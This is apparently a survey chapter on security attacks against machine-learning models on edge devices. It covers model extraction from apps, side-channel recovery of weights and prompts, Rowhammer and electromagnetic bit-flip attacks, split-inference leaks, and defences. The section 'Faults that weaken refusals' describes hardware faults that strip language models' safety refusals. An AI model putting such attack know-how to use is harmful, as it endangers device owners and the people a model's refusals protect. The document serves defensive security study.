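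In a later talk, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2021) said they had contacted 12 major vendors and heard back from five. Two of the five had not known about the leak or its impact, and two knew about the impact but had no good solution.

In a newer survey, *All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction*, Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) covered more than 200,000 Android apps and recovered about 16,500 models. According to a summary by Tsiatsikas and colleagues, extraction from the app's own files succeeded for 49% of all models and 34% of unique ones. More advanced methods, such as searching memory or measuring emissions, worked in the laboratory but often failed on real apps, which suggests that encrypting a model still gives some protection. Because the 2020 survey counted apps rather than models, comparing the two surveys can't show whether protection improved in between.

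An attacker may be able to use a model without reading its weights. DeMistify, another tool in Tsiatsikas and colleagues' review, finds the parts of an app's code that prepare the input and run the model, then writes a script that reuses them. It worked on 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps, despite encryption and code obfuscation. With a tool like this, the attacker can query a private copy of the model without limit.

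Many developers fine-tune a public model, so an attacker can also use that public model to prepare an attack. Huang, Hu and Chen (2021), in *Robustness of on-device Models*, compared the models in ten Android apps with those on TensorFlow Hub, a public library. They used the closest matches to prepare adversarial examples and successfully attacked all ten apps.

### From a compiled file to gradients

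A TFLite file contains a model's architecture and weights, but the software that runs it computes outputs but not gradients. Researchers, including Huang and colleagues, therefore used to attack such models through surrogates. Zhou, Gao and colleagues showed in *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (2024) that relying on surrogates underestimates the danger. Their tool, REOM, translates a compiled model into a format that supports gradients.

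The translation must handle both 8-bit weights and operations that exist only in the phone format. REOM uses the scale and zero-point in the file to turn the stored integers back into decimal numbers, and replaces the phone-only operations with equivalent standard ones. It converted 226 of 244 models from Android apps, while existing tools converted 16. In tests on nine image classifiers, each converted model's accuracy was within 1.4 percentage points of the original's.

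Zhou and colleagues then used PGD on the nine converted models to produce altered pictures, which they tested on the original models. For comparison, they also prepared attacks on surrogates made by fine-tuning similar public models. The table shows the share of correctly classified pictures that the original models misclassified after each attack, for a small change to the picture (0.01) and one a hundred times as large (1.0).

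| Classifier | Surrogate, 0.01 | Surrogate, 1.0 | Converted model, 0.01 | Converted model, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 4.6% | 10.2% | 89.0% | 99.7% |
| Plants | 2.6% | 41.4% | 72.3% | 99.9% |
| Cassava disease | 1.3% | 30.9% | 58.0% | 99.9% |
| Birds | 1.3% | 27.7% | 56.0% | 99.5% |
| Insects | 0.6% | 23.9% | 41.8% | 96.3% |
| Fruit | 0% | 4.0% | 2.9% | 99.6% |
| Skin cancer | 0% | 3.0% | 1.9% | 100% |
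| Plant disease | 0% | 2.0% | 0.8% | 100% |
| Sign language | 0% | 12.4% | 0.6% | 100% |

The best-known result of this study is a rise in attack success from 10.23%, with a large change made on the surrogate, to 89.03%, with a small change made on the converted model. Both figures are for the classifier of everyday objects, and the gap for that classifier is even wider when the changes are the same size. But 89.03% is far from typical, because the small change fooled four of the nine classifiers less than 3% of the time.

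The small change may also be impractical. If the 0.01 is the total distance across a picture of 224 × 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1, spreading it evenly would change each value by about 0.00003, less than a hundredth of one brightness level. Saving the picture as an ordinary image file would erase it. With the larger change, which is a more realistic test, the converted models gave a success rate of at least 96% on every classifier, and the surrogates gave between 2% and 41%. A surrogate trained on the target's own answers might have done better than these fine-tuned public models.

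Some developers compile a model into machine code instead of shipping a readable file. Zhou and colleagues thought that models compiled with one such system, TVM, would be safe from REOM but perhaps not from later tools. In their review, Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a tool from the same year that can recover such models. It uses machine learning to recognise the compiled operations, and it recovered 18 common models with 99% accuracy. Adversarial attacks prepared on the recovered models then reduced the originals' accuracy by 89% on average. Another team covered in the review reconstructed models from commercial apps, along with the surrounding code, and found that 47% of the apps it tested were potentially vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

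### How a chip's emissions reveal weights

An attacker who has the device but can't read the model file can take measurements while the model runs. Switching bits between 0 and 1 takes energy, so a chip's power use and the electromagnetic field around it depend slightly on the numbers it is processing, which makes them side channels.

Suppose a secret weight is either 3 or 5, and the attacker feeds in the values 3, 5 and 11. If the weight is 3, the products are 9, 15 and 33, which contain two, four and two 1s in binary. If the weight is 5, the products are 15, 25 and 55, with four, three and five 1s. The attacker measures the chip's power use for each input. A peak at the second input fits a weight of 3 and rules out 5.

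Real attacks use a method called correlation power analysis, which compares thousands of candidate values for each weight and keeps the one whose predictions best match the measurements. Each recording of the signal during a run is called a trace, and an attacker needs many traces because other activity on the chip obscures the effect of any single value. A common variation counts how many bits change when one value overwrites another.

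The attacker also has to recover the weights in order. A network multiplies each input by a weight and adds the product to a running total, so the attacker needs the earlier weights to predict the next total. The attacker likewise needs the first layer's output to recover the second layer, and so on through the network.

The architecture is easier to obtain than the weights, and some methods need no probe. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe an attack that recovered architectures from the timing of operations on a phone's graphics processor. It was 97.2% accurate even when the developer had disguised the operations' names. Another attack gathered information from the memory cache that programs on a device share, which made model extraction up to 5.8 times as effective as it was without that information.

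Researchers first recovered weights from small networks on microcontrollers in 2019. A graphics processor is harder to attack because it runs many calculations at once, and each adds noise to the others. BarraCUDA, published in 2025, nevertheless recovered weights from a convolutional network on a Jetson Nano, a small board with a graphics processor. The attackers held an electromagnetic probe close to the chip and needed millions of traces.

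*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) improved on this using a newer board, the Jetson Orin Nano. BarraCUDA modelled the energy use of a single thread of computation. *Kraken* adds up the energy of all the threads that use the same weight at the same moment, which reduced the average number of traces needed to between 100,000 and 300,000. Combining three such moments identified one weight after about 10,000 traces.

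The attackers used infrared images to position a probe directly over the bare chip and recorded the signal with a laboratory oscilloscope. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network with 8-bit weights. They chose the inputs, setting three of every four to zero so that each result depended on only one weight. An attacker who can't choose the inputs would probably need more traces.

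### Emissions from a metre away

Horvath and colleagues also tried to read weights from a distance. They ran a language model with 1 billion parameters on an RTX 4090, a powerful desktop graphics card, and picked up the card's emissions with an antenna and a software-defined radio. The antenna was 100 centimetres from the chip, with glass in between.

The attack targeted one weight in each of three matrices and assumed that the attacker already knew the seven weights before it. That left 5,106 candidate values. After 2 million traces, the attack ranked the correct value first in one matrix, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. Horvath and colleagues call this a proof of concept and say it is not yet practical to exploit.

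The RTX 4090 is far more powerful than a typical edge processor, so the leak is not specific to edge devices. Hardware in a data centre probably leaks too, but an attacker would have to get an antenna close to the right server and keep it there while collecting millions of traces. This is easier with a stolen camera, because the attacker can take as long as necessary.

### Why copying a whole network is much harder

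Qaiss and colleagues argued in November 2026 that nobody has extracted every layer of a trained model of realistic depth from an edge device in this way. Their group includes Peter Horvath, Lejla Batina and Yuval Yarom, who also worked on the BarraCUDA and *Kraken* attacks.

In a simulation, the attacker knew the model's architecture and could measure without error how many bits changed at each step. Under these conditions, the standard attack on AES, a widely used encryption method, recovers the key from fewer than ten traces. Copying a neural network took far more traces, even when the attacker only wanted a copy as accurate as the original and did not need every weight to match.

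| Network | Layers to extract | Weights | Traces for an equally accurate copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 8 | 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | More than 200,000 |

The number of traces needed grew exponentially with the number of layers, while the number of weights made little difference. The attack on ResNet-18 failed with 200,000 traces, and the computation cost more than $5,000. An exact copy is even harder to make, and 150,000 perfect traces did not recover every weight even for the small network.

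Rounding is one reason. The networks used 16-bit floating-point numbers, which are further apart the larger they get. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring values are about 0.008 apart. If the running total is 8, adding either 0.0010 or 0.0011 leaves it at 8, so the attacker can't tell which weight produced the product. The deeper layers are also a problem because a classifier discards detail from layer to layer. Its later layers therefore process less varied numbers, and the attack relies on variety to distinguish one candidate from another.

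Earlier experiments avoided some of these difficulties. BarraCUDA attacked a network with random weights. Qaiss and colleagues imitated its setting with 12.24 million traces, gave the attack the correct earlier values at every step, and adjusted the simulated noise until the results matched BarraCUDA's. The attack recovered 86% of the weights in the first layer and 76% in the second. With the same noise, but with a trained network and an attack that had to rely on its own earlier guesses, recovery fell to 34% in the first layer and 2% in the second.

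This is strong evidence against the idea that anyone with a probe can copy a modern network, but the noise level is an estimate based on one earlier experiment. More importantly for edge devices, Qaiss and colleagues tested only floating-point networks and suggest that integer networks may be easier to attack. Most edge models use 8-bit integers, as did the layer that *Kraken* recovered. Edge models also tend to have fewer layers, and microcontrollers do less in parallel. A small integer network on a slow chip may therefore be much easier to copy than ResNet-18, but nobody in these studies has extracted a complete, realistic one.

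A partial copy can still help an attacker fool the original model, and a few correct layers may be enough. Qaiss and colleagues kept the layers they had recovered and trained the remaining ones on ordinary pictures. The more layers they had recovered, the fewer pictures they needed and the better their adversarial examples transferred to the original.

### Prompts and answers from a language model

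Emissions can also reveal what a user is doing. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (October 2026), Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues recovered words and prompts from Llama 3.2, with 1 billion parameters quantised to 4 bits, running on a Raspberry Pi 5. The model's weights are public, so the secret information at risk was the user's conversation.

The attack targets the last step before the model produces each word. In this step, the model multiplies the hidden state, a list of 2,048 numbers that summarises the conversation so far, by a large matrix to score every token in its vocabulary. This takes about 22 milliseconds on the Raspberry Pi and produces a long, regular signal. Alhalawani and colleagues recorded the signal with a high-end oscilloscope and a probe held against the underside of the circuit board, without interacting with the device's software during the attack.

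An attacker first has to train a classifier on traces from a similar device. Alhalawani and colleagues recorded about 2,400 traces for each of 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer" and "depression". Their classifier identified 97.2% of new traces correctly, and 89% when trained on only 250 traces per word.

To recover words outside the fixed list, they trained a second network to estimate the hidden state from the trace. Multiplying the estimate by the public matrix gives a score for each of the 128,256 tokens. For words from the training list, this method picked the right token 94.3% of the time. For 25 new words, an improved version put the right one among its top 100 guesses in 67% of cases, but never among its top five. An attacker might learn that a conversation is about illness, but not which illness.

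The hidden state also carries information about the prompt. Alhalawani and colleagues trained a third network to turn the hidden state back into text. Each of their 1,024 test prompts asked the model to say "hello" followed by a single secret word, and the network's output contained that word in 88.7% of the tests. A real question contains far more that the attacker doesn't know, so this is weak evidence that someone could reconstruct a private conversation.

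The laboratory conditions also made the attack easier. Alhalawani and colleagues fixed the processor's speed and used a signal from the device to line up the traces. A real attacker would have to line them up by recognising patterns in the recording. The test traces came from the same collection as the training traces, and the researchers expect changes between sessions to make the attack harder. They did not test a graphics processor.

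Local processing does not protect a user from someone who can hide a probe in the device. Hiding one is more plausible in a shared clinic terminal than in a phone that its owner carries.

### Encryption and obfuscation

Encrypting the model file takes little effort and stops anyone who only unpacks the app's installation file. It protects much less against someone who controls the phone, because the decrypted model is exposed in memory while the app runs.

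Obfuscation makes a model hard to understand instead of hiding it. *ModelObfuscator* (Zhou, Grundy and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that gives layers meaningless names, moves their parameters out of the model file, disguises the structure, and adds false connections and extra layers. It also builds a matching version of the TFLite software, so the phone still computes the right answers. In tests on ten models, the tool defeated the existing tools for reading models, added a negligible delay, and increased the models' storage by about 20%.

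The obfuscated model still has to work, however, so an attacker can run it and record its outputs. Sun and colleagues had noted that obfuscation doesn't prevent a thief from reusing a model, and DeMistify later automated such reuse. Obfuscation is most useful against attacks that need gradients. REOM's 18 failures support this, since all involved custom or outdated operations that the tool could not match to standard ones.

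### Secure hardware

Many phone and edge processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, whose memory the rest of the device cannot read. A model inside it stays hidden even from someone who controls the operating system. The main drawback is that the protected area has little memory and often no access to the graphics processor, so a large model will not fit or will run slowly.

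Most of the designs in Tsiatsikas and colleagues' review therefore protect only part of the model. MirrorNet runs a main network outside the protected area and a small companion network inside it that corrects the main network's intermediate results. A thief who copies the main network gets a model without the corrections. TSQP, a design for quantised models, keeps the integers outside the protected area and the scales inside. In the earlier example, an attacker would see the stored weight 27 but not the scale of 0.02 that turns it into 0.54.

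Protecting only part of a model still leaves an attacker with useful information. The integers show the relative sizes of all the weights that share a scale, and the attacker can build a surrogate starting from whatever runs outside the protected area. Because the device has to return answers, the attacker can also train an imitation on them. Tsiatsikas and colleagues note that researchers have found ways to bypass the hardware protection itself. The protected area is also usually part of the same chip, so it does not by itself stop the chip's emissions.

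### Protection against side channels

A device can hide the link between its emissions and its weights by shuffling, or doing the multiplications in a random order. The attacker then can't tell which weight was in use at a given moment in the trace. Another method, masking, combines each secret value with random numbers so that the chip never processes the value itself. Horvath and colleagues expect both methods to hinder attacks from close range, and Alhalawani and colleagues suggest them for protecting prompts.

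Masking and obfuscation take extra computation, and small devices have little to spare. Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which Huckelberry and colleagues found both methods too demanding for microcontrollers. Huckelberry's group recommended built-in features instead, such as locks that stop outsiders from reading the chip's memory and checks that the device starts only approved software. These features add little overhead and block the easiest way to copy a model, but a probe can still pick up emissions from the chip.

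Metal shielding needs no computation, and Horvath and colleagues say it would solve the problem of emissions at a distance. It protects much less against an owner who can open the case and remove the shielding.

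## Corrupting the weights in a device's memory

An attacker who can access a device may be able to change a model's weights as well as read them. Memory stores each weight as a string of bits, and flipping one bit changes the weight. The model keeps running with the wrong value, usually until somebody reloads it.

### How a stored bit flips

Phones, single-board computers and servers hold a running model in DRAM, memory that stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell. The charge leaks, so the memory has to refresh every cell many times a second. The cells sit in rows, and each time a program opens a row, the rows beside it lose a little extra charge. In a Rowhammer attack, a program opens the same rows so often that a bit in a neighbouring row flips before the next refresh. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) found in *GPUHammer* that flipping a bit took at least 12,300 openings within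 about 22 milliseconds on one workstation graphics card.

A Rowhammer attacker needs no administrator rights and never accesses the model's own memory. But they must run a program on the same machine, find memory cells weak enough to flip, and get the system to put the model's data there. A malicious phone app or a customer of a shared edge server might manage this. A camera that runs only its maker's software is a poor target unless an intruder breaks in first. Microcontrollers that use only flash memory and SRAM have no DRAM to attack.

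Physical fault injection does not require running a program on the device. The attacker disturbs the chip from outside, for example with a dip in its supply voltage, a laser or an electromagnetic pulse, so that the chip reads or writes the wrong bits. The attacker needs time alone with the device and usually has to open it.

### Why some bits matter far more than others

The table shows what single flips do to an 8-bit weight and to a 32-bit scale factor, the step size in quantisation.

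| Stored value | Bit that flips | New value |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit weight, 5 | Lowest | 4 |
| 8-bit weight, 5 | Top | −123 |
| 32-bit scale, 0.02 | Lowest | About 0.020000001 |
| 32-bit scale, 0.02 | Top exponent bit | About 6.8 × 10³⁶ |

In a signed 8-bit integer, the top bit counts for −128. The number 5 is 00000101, so flipping the top bit gives −128 + 5 = −123. With a scale of 0.02, the weight the model uses changes from 0.10 to −2.46. That is a large error for one weight, but it is the most that a single bit flip can cause in an 8-bit weight at this scale.

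A 32-bit floating-point number has a sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. A scale of 0.02 is 1.28 × 2⁻⁶, and the format stores the exponent −6 as 121, or 01111001. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11111001, or 249, which represents an exponent of 122. The scale becomes 1.28 × 2¹²², so every weight that shares it is multiplied by 2¹²⁸.

In a full-precision model, every weight has exponent bits like these. Lin and colleagues used Rowhammer on five image classifiers with 16-bit floating-point weights. A single flip in a top exponent bit cut ResNet50's accuracy from 80.3% to 0.1% or less, while flips in fraction bits had almost no effect. (These are the worst results from 50 attempts per model, but eight attempts were usually enough.)

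Quantising to integers limits random damage because it removes the exponent from nearly all the weights. However, a few values stay at high precision. These include scale factors, the biases that an image classifier adds to each layer's sums (often 32-bit integers), and the values that language models use to keep their activations within a normal range. Flipping the top bit of a 32-bit integer changes it by about 2.1 billion steps, compared with 128 for an 8-bit weight.

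### CoarseHammer

Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, found that flipping one random bit among the high-precision values of ResNet18 typically lowered accuracy by 75 percentage points, while flipping one among its 8-bit weights typically caused no loss. The 8-bit weights hold between 90.3% and 99.8% of the stored bits in the convolutional networks they studied, so a random flip nearly always hits one of these weights and does little harm.

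Their attack, CoarseHammer, targets the high-precision values and can use a flip in any of their bits. The attacker must know the model's architecture but needs neither its weights nor test data. Abumandour and colleagues tested it on six convolutional networks, five for images and one for spoken commands, and on four language models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. They first assumed ideal placement, meaning that every bit the attacker picks flips. They counted an attack as successful if it reduced accuracy to the level of always giving the most common answer.

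Depending on the model, CoarseHammer succeeded in 81.5% to 100% of runs, and the median successful run needed at most 24 bit flips. ResNet18 took 4 and ResNet50, the largest of the convolutional networks, took 14. But among the four language models, the smallest took the most flips, so size alone doesn't predict how many flips a model can withstand. Storing the ordinary weights in fewer bits did not protect the models, since the high-precision values stayed unchanged.

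In real memory, only some cells can flip. Suppose one cell in 100 million is weak enough to flip, and the attacker can choose among the 262,144 pages in a gigabyte of memory. The chance that at least one page has a weak cell at a given position is about 262,144 / 100,000,000, or 0.26%. Earlier attacks needed to flip several specific bits, and in simulations with weak cells this rare, three such attacks never reduced a model to guessing. CoarseHammer reduced models to guessing in up to 84% of runs, because so many different flips would work.

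Abumandour and colleagues also carried out the whole attack on an Intel server with ordinary memory. The table gives median results for some of the models.

| Model | Parameters | Before | After | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS-CNN (spoken commands) | 22,600 | 92.0% | 9.0% | 9.6% |
| MobileNetV1 (person detection) | 211,000 | 85.4% | 50.2% | 50.0% |
| ResNet18 | 11.2 million | 95.9% | 10.1% | 11.2% |
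| ResNet50 | 23.5 million | 96.1% | 13.4% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3.2 billion | 62.2% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

After preparation, each attack took about half a minute. The server's memory was much weaker than in the hardest simulation, with about 37 weak cells per million in the part examined. Some of the models are typical of edge devices, but the machine was a server, so the experiment is better evidence that quantised models are fragile than that phones are easy to attack.

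### Faults that weaken refusals

A model that has been reduced to guessing is obviously broken, and its owner will probably restart it. A fault that only stops a language model from refusing harmful requests is harder to notice.

Zahran, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2025), in *On Jailbreaking Quantized Language Models Through Fault Injection Attacks*, simulated such faults in three models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters, assuming an attacker with white-box knowledge. Quantisation made the attack harder. With 25 changes, the success rate was above 80% for 16-bit floating-point models, but below 50% for 8-bit integer models and below 20% for models in an 8-bit floating-point format. With up to 150 bit flips, the integer models became highly vulnerable too, while the rate for the 8-bit floating-point models stayed below 65%.

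One concern is that refusal may depend on a small part of a model. In *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?* (October 2026), Karamat and Chamon looked for weights in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that mattered for refusing but less for general ability. When they set 0.19% of the model's weights to zero, it failed to refuse 53% of plain harmful requests. Its score on a short test of general ability fell only from 52.2% to 51.6%.

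But 0.19% of such a model is about 13 million weights, far more than any attack described here has flipped. Karamat and Chamon edited the weights in software and present the result as a guide to which parts need protection. They left comparing these weights with randomly chosen ones to later work, so it is unclear how much more these weights matter than others.

In *FATCAT*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) caused faults in real hardware by aiming electromagnetic pulses at two Jetson edge boards. On one board, a single well-placed pulse while the model was loading reduced a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's refusals from 98 out of 100 harmful requests to between 23 and 35, and those of a Gemma model of the same size from 93 to 47. Many of the answers were too vague or garbled to be dangerous. General knowledge scores fell by about one point at most. Scale factors were especially vulnerable,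 as the worked example would suggest.

The main experiments used laboratory equipment, but Horvath and colleagues confirmed that a kit costing less than $1,000 can also cause faults on one of the boards. The boards' memory encryption did not prevent the attack. It hides the contents but doesn't check whether they have changed, so a damaged block decrypts to random values.

Someone who wants harmful answers from a freely available model can remove the refusals from their own copy much more easily than they can cause a physical fault. Physical faults matter more for private models that never leave the device, and for models that control machines. Horvath and colleagues also aimed pulses at a board driving a small robot arm, and some pulses made the arm lunge towards a person's hand. Of 163 pulses during start-up, 17% corrupted the model. In most of these cases the model produced invalid numbers,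 which software can catch, but in a third it planned large, erratic movements.

### Adversarially trained and pruned models

Adversarial training protects a model against altered inputs, but it may make the model less tolerant of altered weights. Dangarikar and Merkel tested this on a small network that reads handwritten digits in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (August 2026). They set a growing share of its weights to zero to imitate a common hardware defect. The adversarially trained version lost accuracy sooner than the normally trained one, and the gap became clear once more than 20% of the weights were faulty.

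They suggest that adversarial training produces a finely adjusted decision boundary, which faults push back towards the data, but they did not test this explanation. An earlier study they cite found the same sensitivity in a different type of network.

Pruning had no consistent effect. With 40% of weights faulty, adversarially trained networks averaged 70% accuracy without pruning and 94% after 40% pruning and retraining, but the unpruned networks' accuracy varied so much across five runs (a standard deviation of 31 points) that the gap may be due to chance.

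These faults also differ from an attacker's bit flips because they affect a large share of the weights, and a weight stuck at zero can't become very large. The study is a good reason to test an adversarially trained model for faults before relying on it, but it doesn't show that fewer bit flips would break such a model.

### Shared servers and error-correcting memory

Electromagnetic pulses mainly threaten edge devices, since attackers can rarely get close to a server. Rowhammer threatens both edge devices and servers. In the attack by Lin and colleagues, the attacker and the victim take turns using the same graphics card, as customers of a cloud service might.

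The danger depends on the hardware and on how the provider shares it. Lin and colleagues saw no bit flips on an A100, a data-centre card that uses a different type of memory, HBM. *GPUBreach* (2026) notes that nobody had yet demonstrated Rowhammer on server cards with recent HBM. Providers can also give each customer a separate part of the memory, or a whole card, which stops one customer from tampering with another's model in this way. A hosted model on a cheap shared card may therefore be more exposed than one on a dedicated data-centre card.

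Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra check bits with the data. The usual kind corrects one flipped bit in each small block and detects two. ECC took up 6.5% of the memory and slowed AI programs by 3% to 10% on the workstation card that Lin and colleagues tested. *GPUBreach* found two cloud providers that rented out such cards with ECC switched off by default.

ECC stopped the early attacks on graphics cards, but members of the same group have since defeated it. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produced up to 500 times as many bit flips per gigabyte as the best earlier attack, enough for some blocks to contain two or three. With ECC on, one card suffered an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and each error disabled the card until it was reset. The researchers also used such errors to gain administrator control. Horvath and colleagues say that many edge accelerators have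 no ECC, and that a strong pulse can flip more bits together than ECC can correct.

Other defences keep programs further apart in memory. Abumandour and colleagues expect two of them to stop CoarseHammer. ZebRAM, which leaves empty rows between rows of data, can use up to half the memory, or 4 GB on an 8 GB phone. Citadel, which separates the memory of different programs, uses 7.2% of the memory on average, or about 0.6 GB on the same phone.

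### Checking the weights

A device can also look for damage after it happens by calculating a hash, a short fingerprint of the weights, and comparing it with a trusted copy. Hashing a whole language model before every answer would cause delays, so Horvath and colleagues suggest checking while the device is idle, or checking only the most sensitive parts.

Abumandour and colleagues found that most existing defences protect only the ordinary weights, not the values that CoarseHammer attacks. In their language models, these values take up less than 0.04% of the stored bits, or under 1.5 MB for a 3-billion-parameter model at 8 bits, so checking them frequently should take little computation. An attacker could still target the ordinary weights by flipping more bits.

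A hash of the stored weights also misses a fault that corrupts data only on its way to the processor. A device can catch such a fault by repeating an operation and comparing the results, which roughly doubles the work for that operation. Clipping extreme values inside the network seems less useful. It made no difference to CoarseHammer's success against the six convolutional networks, because 8-bit arithmetic already clips values to nearly the same limits.

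### Proving that a flip does no harm

Formal verification can prove before release that certain bit flips will not change a model's answer. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, describe a tool that replaces a weight with the range of values that bit flips could give it, then calculates how much the output could change. If this rough calculation can't rule out a wrong answer, the tool passes the case to a slower, exact solver. The tool also identifies the vulnerable weights, so a maker can protect only those.

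The tool checked whether flipping any single bit could change the answer for a given picture in networks with 8-bit weights that recognise handwritten digits. The two networks with 10 units per layer failed for all 20 pictures, while the two with 100 units per layer passed for all 20. This suggests that very small networks are more fragile, although a network with five layers of 50 units also failed for all 20.

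The proofs take a lot of computation. For the networks with 100 units per layer, the first stage alone took between 12 and 34 minutes on average on a data-centre graphics card. The larger of these two networks has only about 130,000 parameters, yet 54 of its 360 tests exceeded the exact solver's one-hour limit.

The tool also checks faults in only one parameter at a time. Checking every pair in that network would involve about 8.4 billion combinations, and CoarseHammer often needs more than two flips. The tests assumed that biases have as few bits as the weights and that scale factors stay intact, so these proofs do not cover the high-precision values where a single flip does the most damage.

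## Models split, trained and maintained across many edge nodes

A device too small for a whole model can run part of one and leave the rest to other machines. Devices can also train a model together, and a manufacturer may have to maintain thousands of copies of a model for years. These arrangements expose a model to attack in ways that have little to do with its size or compression.

### What a split model sends over the network

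In split inference, a device runs the first layers of a network and sends their output, known as features, to a server that runs the remaining layers. When the input is an image, early features represent simple patterns such as edges and textures, so they still resemble the image, while later features are more abstract. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. An early layer of MobileNet turns these into 401,408 features, and a much later layer into 100,352. A device that stops after the early layer does little computation but must send more values than the image contains.

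The server can keep the later layers and the final answer off the device, so someone who breaks into the device gets only part of the model. *Edge-Only Universal Adversarial Attacks in Distributed Learning* (Rossolini, Baldi and colleagues, 2024) tests how much protection this gives. The attacker has the weights on the device and a small collection of pictures, but never sees the server's weights or answers.

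This attacker can't calculate which change to a picture will produce a wrong answer, so the attacker looks for a change that distorts the features instead. The attacker adds the same pattern to many pictures and adjusts the pattern until their features differ as much as possible in direction from those of the originals. This pattern, called a universal perturbation, fools the model on most pictures, and the attacker can prepare it in advance.

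The table shows accuracy on ImageNet photographs. Networks like these normally classify roughly 70% to 80% of them correctly. The middle column shows the best result for an attacker who has no part of the target model and uses a different network as a surrogate.

| Network | Attacker has the first quarter | Attacker has a different network | Attacker has the whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 0.6% | 11.2% | 0.7% |
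| ResNet50 | 0.7% | 8.7% | 0.7% |
| VGG16 | 0.8% | 8.8% | 0.4% |
| Wide-ResNet101 | 21.0% | 20.0% | 1.8% |

For three of the four networks, the first quarter of the model was about as useful to an attacker as the whole model. Wide-ResNet101 was more resistant, but its size doesn't explain this well, since VGG16 has slightly more parameters.

Hiding the later layers largely stopped the attacker from choosing which wrong answer the model gave. When the goal was to have every picture classified as brain coral, an attacker with only the first quarter of the network succeeded at most 4.3% of the time, compared with 68% to 90% for an attacker with everything except the final classification step.

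Limiting the attacker to part of the network also helped more when the network was already somewhat robust. Rossolini and colleagues trained a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 with universal perturbations, then attacked it with perturbations twice as strong as those used in training. The network's accuracy was 83% on clean images. Depending on the target class, it fell to between 40% and 69% when the attacker had only the first quarter of the network, and to between 18% and 35% when the attacker had all of it.

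All these tests added the pattern to digital pictures. An intruder who controls a camera can already send the server any picture they like, so the attack matters most when someone takes one device apart and uses the pattern against other devices.

### Attacks from intercepted features

An attacker may not need any of the model's weights. Rossolini, Brau and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting edge features for transferable adversarial attacks in distributed machine learning*, considered an attacker who can submit images and record the features sent to the server. The recording is a long list of numbers that doesn't show how the server arranges them in a grid. But features from neighbouring positions tend to rise and fall together, and this pattern repeats at intervals that reveal the grid's width. With 512 recordings, they estimated the width correctly in every case they checked.

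The attacker then trains a surrogate to reproduce the target's features as well as its answers. On CIFAR-10, PGD examples with ε = 8/255 fooled the target 96% of the time if the surrogate had learned from the features, and 61% if it had not. Another attack combines a surrogate with up to 100 queries per image. Its success rate against a ResNet56 rose from 69% to 96%.

The features therefore strengthened an attack that already succeeded more than half the time. The gain was smaller on a dataset of house numbers, where the success rate against MobileNetV2 was 74% without features and 73% to 88% with them, depending on where the engineers had split the network. A surrogate split at a very different depth from the target can do worse than one trained without features. However, the attacker can try several depths and keep the surrogate that is most accurate on clean pictures.

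Ordinary encryption would stop a simple eavesdropper, but Rossolini and colleagues assume that the attacker gets around it, for example by extracting the key from the device through a side channel. They also describe a case that needs no interception, in which a company sells a split model as a service. Each customer's device produces the features legitimately, so a malicious customer can use them to prepare attacks on other customers.

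### Rebuilding the input

Features can also reveal what a camera recorded. *A Security Analysis of CNN Partitioning Strategies for Distributed Inference* (Mehrafrooz, Siyadatzadeh et al., 2026) studied networks that run entirely on several edge devices, with an attacker who intercepts the data sent between two of them. The attacker first submits 40,000 pictures as an ordinary customer and records the data that each produces. These pairs are enough to train a decoder, a network that turns intercepted data back into pictures. The attacker then uses the decoder on other people's data.

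The study compares three ways to divide the work. Each device can run some of the layers, a segment of every layer, or a complete copy of the network on one tile of the picture. An attack counted as successful if the network assigned the rebuilt picture to the same class as the original.

Division by layers leaked the most, because one connection carries everything the next layer needs, and division by tiles leaked the least. Early layers leaked more than late ones. Using more devices reduced the leak from segments and tiles, since each connection then carried a smaller share, but made no difference to division by layers.

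The advantage of tiles depends on this measure of success. A tile is a piece of the original picture, so an eavesdropper can look at it without a decoder. If it contains a face, the eavesdropper can see the face even if the network can't identify the rest of the scene.

*Conditioning Source and Velocity*, a November 2026 paper on the same kind of picture reconstruction, points out that a network discards detail as it computes. The paper treats the missing detail as something a decoder must generate, so a sharp rebuilt picture of a stranger's face may be partly invented.

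Mehrafrooz and colleagues argue that small devices often leave these connections unencrypted because encryption is too slow. On one processor, a device's share of the work took 0.12 seconds without encryption and 4.43 seconds with it, about 36 times as long. Across their tests, encryption increased time and energy use by a factor of 3 to 36. All three processors were old designs that lack the encryption instructions built into most newer phone chips, so the overhead should be much smaller on a recent phone, but it may still be a serious problem for a cheap sensor.

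Encryption can't hide the features from the server. *What Does the Server See?* (2026) describes an attack on split language models in which the server follows the rules but tries to work out the user's prompt. The server starts with a guess in the model's internal representation of words, runs it through a copy of the device's layers, and adjusts it until the activations match those the device sent. The attack can work because different prompts almost always produce different activations.

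The same danger arises when volunteers each host some layers of a large model to share its cost. *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (Qu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) showed that a participant can recover a prompt from the activations it receives from the previous participant. The defence in *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Schatbakhsh, 2026) trains the device to send activations that contain as little information about the prompt as the task allows. It reduced the success of such attacks by up to 35%, which leaves much of the leak in place.

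### Nodes that alter the features

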